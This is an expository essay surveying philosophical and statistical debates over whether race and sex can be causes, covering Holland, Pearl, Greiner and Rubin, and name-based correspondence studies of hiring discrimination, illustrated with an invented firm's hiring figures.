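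Marcellesi objects to premise 3 by asking why anyone should think that a person's race could not have been different. The only support he finds is a rule that Holland states in 2003, that a variable is causal if it could be a treatment in some experiment, however impractical. Read literally, the rule implies nothing about variables that could not be treatments. Marcellesi charitably reads it as excluding them, and Holland's 1986 paper supports this reading, since Holland writes there that causes are "only" those things that could be treatments. The rule confuses what could have happened with what an experimenter could bring about. The early universe might have been slightly hotter, though no experimenter could have made it so. An effect requires only that things could have been otherwise, so Marcellesi suggests a different slogan, "No causation without counterfactual states".

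He also argues that race satisfies Holland's rule anyway. Suppose that a person's race depends on biological factors and on environmental factors, including social and cultural ones. Thirty days after conception, an experimenter randomly assigns both, using genetic engineering for the biology and swapping embryos between mothers for the environment. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it involves no contradiction and seems to break no law of nature. Holland held that ethical and practical obstacles don't stop something from being a cause.

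The embryo experiment answers the objection about identity well, because the same embryo could end up in either group. But Marcellesi notes that if belonging to a race means having ancestors of that race, the experiment does not assign race, because an embryo's biological parents stay the same.

Holland's best response is to borrow Rubin's point about ambiguity. Many combinations of genes and upbringing would count as the same race but lead to different lives. An embryo placed with a rich Black family receives a different treatment from one placed with a poor Black family, so the size of the "effect of race" depends on how the experimenter mixes them. Marcellesi could fix the mixture, say by drawing families in the proportions found in today's population. This would produce a definite average, but another experimenter could defend a different mixture. The experiment also doesn't solve the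 problem of timing. Everything after the thirtieth day is a result of the treatment, so even if somebody ran the experiment, it would yield only an effect like the 0.22, which includes every later consequence.

Marcellesi's positive argument is that we cannot explain racial discrimination unless race is a cause. He imagines a society with two racial groups, A and B, and a single employer who sets every wage. Workers in the two groups have the same degrees from the same school, have the same experience and skills, and work equally hard, but the As earn 30% less. The obvious explanation for why a particular A worker earns less than a B worker in an equivalent job is that she is an A and the employer thinks the work of As is worth 30% less. It also seems true that she would have earned more had she been a B. Holland's view rules out both statements. Marcellesi rejects the rival explanation that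 the employer responds only to perceived race.

Holland could explain the same wages as an interaction between race and the employer's pay rule, with the rule as the treatment. If a B worker earns 100 and an A worker 70, and abolishing the rule would raise the A worker's wage to 100, then the rule costs As 30 and Bs nothing. That explains the gap and identifies what would close it. Marcellesi can fairly answer that the rule harms this worker because she is an A, so race is still part of the explanation. But an explanation can mention race without race having an effect of a definite size. In the imaginary society, the effect has a definite size, 30%, because Marcellesi stipulates that As and Bs differ in nothing else that affects wages, which leaves only one way to imagine the worker as a B. In a real labour market there are many ways, so the size of the effect is ambiguous again.

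### Being a cause and having an effect of a given size

Holland's critics disagree about how race can be a cause. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, sorts them by whether they tie causes to manipulation. Pearl counts race as a manipulable cause, and his *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes the slogan "no causation without manipulation" as a "mantra" that led to a cultural prohibition on calling sex or race causes. Tolbert places Glymour and Glymour, whose 2014 commentary in an epidemiology journal defends sex and race as causes, among those who hold that race is a cause in a way that doesn't involve manipulation. On this view, premise 5 of Holland's argument is false, and the objections about identity and ambiguity don't matter, because a cause doesn't require a well-defined change to a person.

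Daniel and colleagues, who defend the formal methods that Holland and Rubin helped to create, call the dispute "a storm in a teacup". They distinguish the claim that an exposure is a cause of a disease from the claim that it raises the risk of the disease by, say, 20%. They think it would be very strange to deny that sex and race can be causes in the first sense, so they side with Glymour and Glymour against Holland. But epidemiologists mostly want to know the size of the effect, and for that kind of claim Daniel and colleagues think Rubin's worry is decisive.

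Their example is the claim that a group of Caucasians would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. This leaves open whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, whether their genes would have been drawn from those found among Afro-Caribbeans, and whether they would have grown up with their own biological families or with similar Afro-Caribbean ones, and similar in what respect. The 20% figure is meaningful only to readers who answer these questions the same way.

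This is the strongest modern version of Holland's position, and it no longer depends on whether anybody can carry out the change. Daniel and colleagues accept that inheriting a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to cancer, can have an effect. No one can yet intervene on which copy of the gene a child inherits, but it is clear enough what it would mean for the child not to have inherited the mutation, with every other gene and the surrounding conditions unchanged. One could try to extend this to sex by imagining that the fertilising sperm had carried a Y chromosome instead of an X. Race offers no comparably small change to imagine. Holland treated race and sex alike, but on this version of the argument the case against an effect of sex is weaker than the case against an effect of race.

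Glymour and Spiegelman (2017), in *Evaluating public health interventions*, accept that sex and race do not correspond directly to clearly defined interventions, but argue on practical grounds that researchers should estimate their effects. Sex and race are important determinants of health, and estimating their overall effect is often the natural way to start research on disparities. Researchers can then look for the biological and social pathways that produce the effect and design interventions on those pathways. In the invented firm, researchers would start with the 0.22 and then find out how much of it comes from the degree.

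Their approach deals well with timing. Someone who wants the overall effect has no reason to hold schooling or experience fixed, so it matters less that these come after birth. The approach does not resolve the objections about identity and ambiguity. Holland could reply that the useful first step is to describe the gap, a hiring rate 0.22 higher for men than for women, and that researchers can look for the reasons without calling it an effect of sex.

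The reply works when the raw gap is the right place to start, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose the firm had advertised to women mainly during a recession, when it hired few people of either sex. Part of the gap in its records would then be due to the recession, and most analysts would want to remove that part. To justify removing the effect of the recession but not that of the degree, they would have to make the causal claim that a person's sex affects whether she gets a degree but not when the firm advertises.

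### Counterfactuals about impossible people

The philosopher Sara Bernstein is willing to grant premise 3 for many people but rejects the conclusion Holland draws from it. Her *Social Dependence* studies what she calls countersocial counterfactuals, such as "If I had been a man, I would have had an easier time in that meeting". People use them constantly, and she suggests that many of them describe something impossible. The philosophers David Lewis and Timothy Williamson hold the common view that any counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is automatically true and therefore uninformative. Holland's argument relies on this assumption to get from "she could not have been a man" to "there is no fact about how she would have fared as a man".

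Bernstein asks readers to compare two sentences about a Black woman whom the police have stopped:

- If she had not been Black, the police would not have pulled her over.
- If she had not been Black, some tulips in the city would have flowered sooner.

The sentence about the police seems true and the one about the tulips false, even if it was impossible for her not to be Black. If the two differ in truth value, counterfactuals about impossible people can be informative. Bernstein explains this by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones that philosophers use to evaluate counterfactuals. In her view, an impossible world can be closer to ours than a possible one. For example, a world in which Donald Trump is a woman who lost the 2016 election seems closer than one in which Prince William won it. She argues that true counterfactuals of this kind are evidence that social categories are causes,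 just as "if Takashi had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" is evidence that his throw caused the window to shatter.

She also thinks that premise 3 may hold for some people and not for others, because gender may be essential to one person and not to another. The same sentence would then describe something impossible when one person says it and something merely possible when the other does. Researchers would not need to determine for whom the premise holds, since her method treats both cases the same way.

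Of all the critics, Bernstein gives the most complete answer to the objection about identity, but her own examples show that counterfactuals about race remain ambiguous. When Barack Obama ran for president in 2008, people commonly called him "articulate". She argues that to ask whether they would have done so if he hadn't been Black, we have to vary his name, how he presents himself and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago, as well as his skin colour. What to vary depends on the context and on what the speaker means. She separates counterfactuals about a single occasion, such as the meeting, from those about a whole life, such as "If I had been Black, I would not have had the same professional opportunities". For the invented firm, a counterfactual about the single hiring decision points towards the 0.145, and one about the whole life towards the 0.22.

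A defender of Holland can therefore accept Bernstein's verdict on both sentences and still deny that statisticians have anything to estimate. Both figures for the firm favour men, so "she would have had a better chance as a man" is true on either reading. To get a number, someone has to decide which features of the woman's life to keep when imagining her as a man, and Bernstein does not attempt a theory of how to evaluate such cases.

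## How does Pearl define the effect of an attribute that nobody can change?

To estimate how much better a woman's chances would have been as a man, someone has to decide which features of her life would change with her sex. Pearl argues that anyone who has written down a structural causal model has already decided this, because variables that respond to sex change as their equations require and everything else stays the same. He defends this view in *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, and at greater length in his 2018 paper *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*.

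### Causes that need no experimenter

For Pearl, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is a cause because hormone levels and height depend on it, and they would even if no one could ever change a person's sex. To build a model, the analyst draws an arrow to each variable from the variables it responds to directly, without asking whether anyone could change them.

The do-operator is a mathematical operation that the analyst performs on the finished model. Pearl compares it to taking a partial derivative, which is well defined whether or not the equations describe a real engine. He treats do(X = x) as the smallest hypothetical change that would make X equal x, so the result does not depend on how X might have got that value.

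In the invented firm, the hiring rate is 0.16 under do(A = 1) and 0.38 under do(A = 0). The total effect of sex, meaning its whole effect along every path in the model, is therefore −0.22. It includes the damage done by women's lower chance of having a degree, because the degree responds to sex. (Splitting the −0.22 into direct and indirect parts takes a further calculation.)

Pearl uses two sentences about a woman to explain why people feel uneasy about such effects. Almost everyone accepts that "Mary would not have gotten pregnant had she been a man," although nobody can say what else about the universe would have been different. People are less sure about "If Mary were a man, her salary would be higher," because her education and self-esteem might also have been different, and those affect salaries. Pearl thinks the unease is appropriate while someone is building the model and has to find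 out whether sex affects education. Once the model is complete, the answer can be calculated from it.

Hernando Casas, a reader of the blog, asked how anyone could build such a model if they couldn't imagine what else would have been different. Pearl replied that the analyst has to judge which variables are relevant and know which affect which, but can leave the exact functions to the data. The reactions of Mary's peers to a sex-change operation belong in the model only if someone is contemplating one.

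That reply deals with part of Rubin's objection. Surgery at birth and hormones at puberty are different interventions with their own side effects, and do(A = 0) is neither of them. But the answer still depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. A model in which sex affects education and one in which it doesn't will each give a definite salary for Mary as a man, and the two salaries will differ. The ambiguity remains, but Pearl has moved it from the counterfactual to the choice of model, where it's easier to see and argue about.

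### Does obesity shorten life?

Pearl worked out much of this position in a dispute about body weight. Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued that studies comparing the death rates of obese and non-obese people violate the consistency condition. Such studies do not specify how people came to have a given body mass index (weight relative to height), and different ways of reaching the same index can lead to different outcomes for the same person. They called a person's outcome under an index of 20 "too vague a concept" (quoted in Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016).

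Hernán and Robins (2024) illustrate the point with Zeus. On his 35th birthday, someone decides to make him gain 20 kg by age 40 by cutting his exercise, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, identical up to that birthday, someone makes him gain the same 20 kg by feeding him more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. His potential outcome under "a weight gain of 20 kg" would have to be both death and survival. A weight-loss pill avoids this problem because taking it is itself an action. Hernán and Robins don't require perfect precision. For example, the direction a person runs around the park is irrelevant to the effect of exercise, though they say this is only what experts currently agree on.

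Pearl's diagnosis is that the argument confuses a condition, "Zeus is 20 kg heavier", with the means of bringing it about. Write E for exercise, C for calories and W for weight:

W = f_W(E, C, ε_W)

Y = f_Y(W, E, C, ε_Y)

Cutting Zeus's exercise is do(E = low), which affects his heart both directly and through his weight. Setting his weight replaces only the first equation, the one for weight. He then eats and exercises as before but is 20 kg heavier. This third universe differs from the other two, and the model gives one outcome for it.

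Consistency cannot fail in a structural causal model, because it is a theorem there. In Pearl's view, Rubin has to assume consistency only because his potential outcomes start from a treatment that somebody applies, and applying a treatment can have side effects.

The theorem does not fully answer Hernán and Taubman, though, because it applies to variables in the model, and they question whether "obesity", as doctors record it, is such a variable. Pearl agrees that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. An analyst who has only the index must assume that the omitted factors don't matter, which is close to what Rubin assumes. Daniel and colleagues add that structural equations are the more demanding approach here, since they imply consistency for interventions on every variable in the graph, not only on the exposure under study. We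 can also learn about the third universe from records only if some people weigh 20 kg more than others who eat and exercise as they do, for reasons that do not otherwise affect the heart.

Pearl accepts that some instructions, such as "paint the wall red or blue", do not specify a single change, and that a counterfactual based on such an instruction has a range of values unless the analyst adds assumptions. By this rule, the effect of do(race = Black) has one value if "Black" names one condition, but a range if it covers many combinations of ancestry, appearance and upbringing.

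Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, takes a position between the two. In the appendix to *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2018), he calls a hypothetical intervention setting X to x well defined if, for each person in the population, the fact that X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail a single outcome (or a single distribution of outcomes). Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention. Setting a genetic variant meets the definition, for much the same reason that Daniel and colleagues gave about BRCA1. Setting the temperature in a town does not, because for it to have been 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns might also have had to be different, and they could have differed in many ways. Even an intervention that people can carry out may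 not be well defined. For example, "take the pill" is ambiguous if it matters whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening.

Pearl objects to the temperature example. He says the do-operator changes the temperature alone and holds the wind and pressure fixed. VanderWeele thinks his own definition roughly matches the do-operator if X = x is specific enough to determine the outcome.

VanderWeele also makes the test relative to the outcome, which explains the two sentences about Mary better than Pearl's own account does. Every way of imagining Mary as a man entails that she doesn't get pregnant, so it doesn't matter which one the speaker has in mind. It does matter for her salary, because different ways of imagining her as a man can entail different salaries.

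When an exposure comes in several versions, VanderWeele suggests reading its estimated effect as an average over the versions, weighted by how often each occurs among the people who have the exposure. The firm's 0.16 is then an average over all the ways of being a woman among its applicants. This gives the −0.22 a meaning without requiring us to imagine one specific change of sex, though the number would differ in a population with a different mix of versions. The average is a causal effect only if no hidden factor influences both the version a person gets and the outcome, which is hard to check when nobody has listed the versions.

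### Tyres, cigarettes and race

Pearl argues that scientists constantly talk about the effects of things they cannot change directly. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, implies that the pressure in a tyre changes only if its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas changes. Yet nobody objects when people discuss how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Similarly, governments can tax cigarettes and restrict their advertising but cannot directly stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it is a stable biological fact that holds in countries with different advertising. A cigarette tax can reduce cancer only if smoking causes cancer.

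*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) argues that the effect of a variable nobody can set directly, such as cholesterol, limits what people can achieve through it. Suppose a diet changes cholesterol by *a* units, each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by *b*, and the diet affects life expectancy in no other way. In a linear model, the diet's effect on life expectancy is then *ab*. If *b* is zero, neither this diet nor any future diet that works only by changing cholesterol will affect life expectancy.

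The tyre example may carry over to some effects of race. It works because pressure has its own definition, the rate at which gas molecules transfer momentum to the wall, and the ride depends on the pressure, not on how the air got in. Similarly, a recruiter reading a CV may react to the applicant's apparent race without knowing or caring how the applicant came to have it. The comparison is much weaker over a whole life, because the circumstances that determine a child's race, chiefly who the parents are, also affect the child's prospects in other ways, just as exercise affects Zeus's heart apart from his weight. Pearl's method would hold these circumstances fixed and change only the child's race, producing a white child with two Black parents and the same home as before. A model can give that child a definite future, but hardly any real family could supply evidence for it.

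For obesity, Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" running the trial by adding, say, 1% to the fat content of a certain muscle. The instruction is exact, even though no human could follow it. It is much less clear what she should alter to change a child's race. She could alter the child's skin, the recorded ancestry or the way neighbours classify the child, and each change would be a different trial.

The argument about limits doesn't transfer directly either, since nobody proposes to help applicants by changing their race or sex, so the diet has no counterpart here. Policies change how other people and institutions respond to the attribute. In Pearl's most persuasive use of an effect of sex, a policymaker wants to know whether the gender gap in hiring would shrink more if firms made hiring decisions without knowing applicants' gender, or if girls and boys had equal education and training. Answering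 this requires an effect of gender on hiring, broken down by path. If gender has no direct effect at a firm, hiding it from recruiters will achieve nothing, just as a cigarette tax wouldn't improve health if smoking were harmless.

### Would the hired man have been hired as a woman?

Suppose the firm hired a man with a technical degree. We find the probability that it would also have hired him as a woman with the same three steps as in the coin-toss example: we update the distribution of the noise, change the equation for sex, and predict whether the firm hires him.

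Suppose first that each equation uses the same draw between 0 and 1 for both sexes, as in the earlier calculation for the rejected woman. The man has a degree, so his degree draw was below 0.6. As a woman he would have a degree only if that draw was below 0.3, which has probability 0.5. The firm hired him, so his hiring draw was below 0.5. As a woman with a degree he would be hired only if that draw was below 0.3, which has probability 0.6. As a woman without a degree he would be hired only if it was below 0.1, which has probability 0.2.

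Now suppose that each equation has two independent draws, one that applies if the applicant is a man and another if the applicant is a woman. We then can't learn anything about the man's draws as a woman from his record, so his chances had he been a woman are the same as any woman's.

| If the hired man had been a woman | One draw for both sexes | A separate draw for each sex |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the degree | 0.5 | 0.3 |
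| Chance of being hired with it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of being hired without it | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Overall chance of being hired | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The two models agree on everything that anyone could observe, including the hiring rates for men and women with and without degrees and the results of any experiment. If a charity gave degrees to randomly chosen applicants, both models predict that the degree would raise a man's chance of a job by 0.3 and a woman's by 0.2. Even an experimenter who could assign sex at conception would find the same −0.22 under either model, because each person would still be observed as only one sex. Other ways of linking the draws also fit the data, and they give the hired man any probability from 0 to 0.40.

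Complaints usually come from people a firm has rejected. For a rejected woman without a degree, the chance that the firm would have hired her as a man is about 0.25 if the model uses one draw for both sexes and 0.38 if it uses separate draws. In other models that fit the same data, the chance is as high as 0.51. So we can't tell from the records whether she would probably have got the job.

Neither model is very plausible. With one draw, applicants rank in the same order as men and as women, and with separate draws, nothing about a person's diligence or talent carries over from one sex to the other. Most people would guess that something carries over, but no data can show how much.

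The statistician Philip Dawid objected to counterfactuals for this reason. Pearl replied that they are tools, like complex numbers, which have no physical meaning themselves but help people reach testable results. This is a good defence when the final result is a population average, but it does not help with the hired man, since his 0.40 or 0.16 is the final result. Pearl is right that counterfactuals are always well defined relative to a given model, but here two models fit equally well and give different answers.

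Pearl also offers indirect tests of effects that nobody can test directly, and compares them to the way astronomers found Neptune from its pull on Uranus. A model often implies that some variables are independent of others, and data can refute that. But the firm's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence to check against the records. The charity's experiment would test whether some hidden factor affects both degrees and hiring, but not the assumption that nothing affects both sex and hiring.

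### When the observed gap is the total effect

That last assumption is what allows an analyst to read the −0.22 straight from the records. An attribute is exogenous in the relevant sense if no cause of it, seen or unseen, also affects the outcome by another route. Potential outcomes are then independent of the attribute, and

E[Y | A = a] = E[Y(a) | A = a] = E[Y(a)]

The first step uses consistency and the second uses independence. The average outcome among women therefore equals the average outcome if everyone had been a woman.

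Sex at conception comes close to meeting this condition, but race does not, because it is tied to the parents' circumstances. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) leaves race out of its formal analysis for this reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm judges applicants only on polish, which comes from growing up in a wealthy family. It hires 50% of applicants from wealthy families and 20% of the rest. If 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants grew up wealthy, the firm hires 38% of white applicants and 29% of Black applicants. None of this 9-point gap is an effect of the applicants' race if family wealth is a confounder, but all of it is if the difference in wealth counts as an effect of race.

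Adding the parents' race to the graph only moves the problem back a generation, because the parents' race correlates with the grandparents' wealth. Fawkes and colleagues see a dilemma. If race is socially constructed, these inherited differences may be part of what race is, in which case it is unclear what a counterfactual change of race would mean. If race is a natural trait, the counterfactual is clearer, but race correlates with circumstances it did not cause, so the observed gap is not the effect of race.

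### Who gets into the records

Even for sex, which is determined by chance at conception, males and females are guaranteed to be comparable only among everyone conceived. Data usually cover a smaller group, such as applicants, and a person's sex can influence whether they are included.

Fawkes and colleagues examine a model of this kind, of applicants to American law schools, from research on counterfactual fairness. That standard requires a prediction about a person to be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different. The model assumes that sex has no causes and that the noise terms are independent, so it satisfies ignorability. It therefore implies that the male applicants, if they had been born female, would have gone to college, taken the admission test and got the same distribution of marks as the actual female applicants. Fawkes and colleagues ask readers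 to imagine the same model for the 1950s, when most male applicants would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female.

The same problem could distort the invented firm's figure. Suppose that half of each sex is determined, and that all the men apply but only the determined women do. The firm hires 48% of the determined men and 28% of the other men, which averages to 38%, and it hires 16% of the women who apply. Among determined people, who would apply whatever their sex, being a woman lowers the chance of a job by 0.32. Comparing all applicants gives only 0.22, because the women who apply are more determined on average than the men. An analyst who can't observe determination can't correct for this. Fawkes and colleagues compare the difficulty to a medical trial in which some patients die early and nobody can tell which patients would have survived under both treatments.

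They also derive the exact condition under which the simple model can have the right counterfactuals. Whatever a person's other characteristics, their chance of being in the data as a woman must be a fixed multiple of their chance as a man, equal to the ratio of the overall rates at which women and men get into the data. In Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census, women are 0.475 times as likely as men to appear. The dataset includes every person in the census who meets fixed rules, such as having worked some hours and earned more than $100. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her probability of being included as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1. No probability can exceed 1, so no model with independent noise can have the right counterfactuals for this dataset.

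The law-school data don't show such a clear contradiction. Fawkes and colleagues argue that the condition would hold there only if the different influences on who applies happened to cancel out exactly, which they see no reason to expect.

We could avoid the problem by imagining that sex changes at the moment of application, when everyone in the data has already applied. For the invented firm, however, this would give the gap of 0.145 rather than the total effect.

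## What changes when the cause is someone's perception of race?

It is much easier to change what a firm believes about an applicant than to change the applicant. A recruiter who reads the name "Emily" at the top of a CV will probably picture a white woman, and the same recruiter reading the same CV under the name "Lakisha" will probably picture a Black woman. Holland objected that a person of another race would no longer be the same unit, but here the recruiter is the same person either way. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, use this to define an effect of race that fits the potential-outcomes framework. (James Greiner is a lawyer and statistician, and Rubin is the Rubin who found "converting" a girl to a boy ambiguous.)

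### Greiner and Rubin's proposal

When the cause is perceived race, the unit is a decision-maker facing a case, such as a recruiter with an application or a jury with a defendant. The treatment is the race the decision-maker perceives. Y(1) is the recruiter's decision on an application if she perceives the applicant as Black, and Y(0) is her decision on the same application if she perceives the applicant as white.

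The treatment starts when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Anything settled before then is pre-treatment, so an analyst can hold it fixed. Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, defends this rule against two critics who argued that schooling might not be a pre-treatment variable, because an employer may value a woman's schooling differently once it knows she is a woman. Greiner replies that the critics confuse two variables. The number of years she spent in school was settled before the employer learned her sex. The value the employer puts on those years comes later and may depend on her sex, so holding it fixed would hide the discrimination.

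In the invented firm, an applicant has or lacks the technical degree before anyone reads the CV. An analyst who follows Greiner and Rubin therefore holds the degree fixed and gets 0.145 instead of 0.22. Only the firm's belief about the applicant's race has to change.

Greiner and Rubin illustrate their method with studies of death sentences. The most famous, the Baldus study, gathered data on more than 1,000 homicides in Georgia between 1973 and 1979. According to Greiner's *Remembering the Baldus Study, Part I*, it found that the victim's race played a significant role in who was sentenced to death and the defendant's race did not. In the raw figures, which the US Supreme Court later repeated, courts imposed a death sentence in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. Treating perceived race as the cause suits this finding well, because a jury perceives the race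 of both the victim and the defendant, and either perception could have been different. If the unit were the defendant, the victim's race would be an odd sort of treatment.

The results depend on whose perception the researcher studies. Suppose the unit is the jury. The prosecutor has by then chosen the charge and decided to seek death, so both are pre-treatment and the analyst holds them fixed. If the unit is the prosecutor, those decisions are the outcome. A study of juries could therefore find no effect of race in a state where prosecutors seek death mainly for the killers of white people. (The jury also sees only the cases that prosecutors send to trial, which creates a selection problem of its own.)

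The Baldus study reached the Supreme Court in *McCleskey v. Kemp*. Four justices thought its conclusions were enough to show that Georgia's system was unconstitutional. The other five held that the defendant had to show that race had played a role in his own trial. An average effect does not determine the effect in a single case, which is also why it was impossible to say whether the invented firm would have hired a particular man if he had been a woman. Treating perceived race as the cause does not solve this problem, because McCleskey's jury decided his case only once, perceiving him and his victim as the races they were.

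### What the proposal gives up

Greiner writes in a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, that the method works well only if we are willing to "exonerate the decision maker" for whatever happened before the first perception. American law usually does this for employers, who don't have to answer for the bad schools their applicants attended, but it does so less readily for universities. Suppose a university spends less on women's sports because its female students are less interested in sport. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped those preferences, and we may want the university to counteract it. If so, the analyst can't hold the preferences fixed.

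The method also needs a specific decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says that it works for a capital jury or a firm being sued, but not for "the public" or all employers in the United States, because these groups have no single moment of first perception and the counterfactuals are too hard to imagine. He concludes that the method can't be used to study the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or the effect of a candidate's race on election results.

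These limits exclude effects that build up over a life. Suppose women in the invented firm's town hold fewer technical degrees because teachers steered them away from technical subjects as girls. The 0.145 leaves out the effect of that steering. A separate study could treat each teacher as the decision-maker and the degree as an outcome, but the degree is pre-treatment in the study of the firm, and no single starting time covers both studies. Anyone who wants the whole 0.22 still has to define an effect of sex itself.

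Marcellesi also asks why, if perceived race replaces race, perceived work experience shouldn't replace work experience. This objection seems harmless, because a recruiter does respond to the experience she reads about, and researchers can randomise that too. His question about whose perception matters is harder to answer. In his imaginary society a single employer set every wage, but a real wage gap results from decisions by thousands of employers, and Greiner and Rubin concede that their approach has trouble here.

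Marcellesi also asks why the employer perceives a worker as an A. If the reason is skin colour, which may not match race perfectly, the employer will underpay some people who are not As and pay some As fairly. Marcellesi thinks this is discrimination by colour, not by race. Others would say that depends on the employer's belief. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes argue that an employer who rejects people for having names like Latisha or Jamal violates the US Civil Rights Act, whatever race those people consider themselves to be.

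### Experiments that change a name

Researchers can study perceptions by experiment. In a correspondence study, they write matched applications from fictitious people, randomly assign each application a name that suggests a particular race or sex, send the applications to employers, and compare the replies. Random assignment makes the applications under each kind of name alike on average, so ignorability holds by design.

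*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, is the best-known study of this kind. They answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 CVs. Most employers got four, two stronger and two weaker, and one of each pair had a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, so the rate was 50% higher for white-sounding names. A stronger CV also helped applicants with white-sounding names more. By Greiner's rule, the qualifications on the CV are pre-treatment, and the lower value employers put on them when the name sounds Black is part of the effect.

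Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later ran a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest companies in the country. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. Employers contacted roughly a quarter of all applicants, so this was a drop of a little under a tenth.

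The two results are closer than they look. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 percentage points, which made a large ratio because employers in their study called so few people back. The ratio is useful to an applicant deciding how many more CVs to send, but a researcher who wants to know how many decisions depended on the name needs the difference in points.

The larger study also estimated effects for individual companies, the kind of decision-maker that Greiner's method requires. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the gap varied widely between companies because some favoured men and others favoured women. Looking only at the average could therefore have led to the mistaken conclusion that sex made no difference to these employers.

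Correspondence studies measure whether an employer replies, not whether it hires. Sending several CVs to one employer can also violate the assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A manager with time for only two phone calls may ring Emily and Greg and skip Jamal, even though she would have rung him if his CV had been the only one. The measured gap would then include the effect of competition among the invented applicants.

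### What does a name change?

A researcher can control the name on the page but not how the recruiter perceives it, so Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, prefer to describe the treatment as a signal about race instead of a perception of it. Some names signal race more strongly than others. About 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those with the surname Jefferson, according to Wasow and Sen's (2025) lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. Recruiters don't know these percentages, so after picking names from birth certificates, Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not perceive them as Black names, even though they are disproportionately Black.

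Names also carry information about social class. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, discusses survey work by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis on the names Bria and Tamika. In birth records, about 80% of the girls with each name are Black, but the mothers of girls named Bria are nearly four times as likely to have some college education as the mothers of girls named Tamika. Fewer than 30% of Gaddis's respondents associated Bria with being Black, compared with close to 90% for Tamika.

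Suppose that recruiters call back 10% of applicants they take to be white, and that being taken for Black lowers an applicant's callback rate by 3 percentage points. If 90% of recruiters take Tamika to be Black, her rate falls by 2.7 points. If 30% take Bria to be Black, her rate falls by 0.9 points. Dividing each drop by the share of recruiters who formed the belief gives 3 points both times, so a researcher can still estimate the effect from a name that signals race weakly, as long as they have measured that share. But suppose that the name Tamika also makes recruiters think she grew up poor, and that this lowers her rate by another point. Her rate now falls by 3.7 points, and dividing by 0.9 gives 4.1, which overstates the 3-point effect of perceived race.

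The political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey call the missing condition information equivalence (*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, 2018). An experiment that changes one attribute in a description meets this condition if the change doesn't affect people's beliefs about any of the background features. Experiments often fail to meet it. For example, telling people that an imaginary country is a democracy also changes their beliefs about where it is. Specifying a background detail helps control beliefs about that detail and closely related ones, but not about the rest. A CV lists schools, jobs and often an address, so a recruiter has less to guess about class from the applicant's name, but might still guess other things, such as the applicant's accent.

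For race, it is not obvious that researchers should want full information equivalence. Suppose a recruiter thinks Lakisha is Black, infers from this that she is probably unreliable, and rejects her. Her name has changed a belief about something other than race, so information equivalence fails. Yet judging an individual by a racial stereotype is a standard case of discrimination, and Rose counts it as one. The threat to the experiment comes from information that the name conveys apart from race, such as the different class backgrounds of Bria and Tamika. Even this information is hard to separate from race. Gaddis's respondents heard Tamika as a Black name but mostly did not hear Bria as one, though equal shares of the girls with each name are Black. This suggests that people hear a name as Black partly because of class. Rose points out that matching the names on class might therefore remove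 a confounder but also weaken the racial signal.

Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements, some of which are easier to change than others. A researcher can study the effect of an element that is relevant to the question and possible to change. They recommend two designs: exposing people to a racial cue, as correspondence studies do, and using variation within a group to measure the effect of one element, such as skin tone among people who share a racial category. The second design doesn't need a decision-maker with a moment of first perception, so it can address some of the questions that Greiner and Rubin set aside. But it estimates only the effect of that element. Wasow reports in his slides that skin tone explains more economic variation in Haiti than ethnoracial categories do, while in Guatemala the categories play a larger role, so a study of one element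 would measure a different share of racial inequality in each country.

### Why does a made-up name still signal race?

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks that both proposals miss what makes the name experiments work. The bundle of sticks treats a name as a part of race, but swapping Emily for Anne would also change the "name" stick without changing what the recruiter learned about race. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names in order to change what the recruiter learned about race, which makes a name a proxy for race. Greiner and Rubin focus on what the recruiter perceives, but they require a definite perceiver and moment, and we can recognise discrimination in callbacks without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee.

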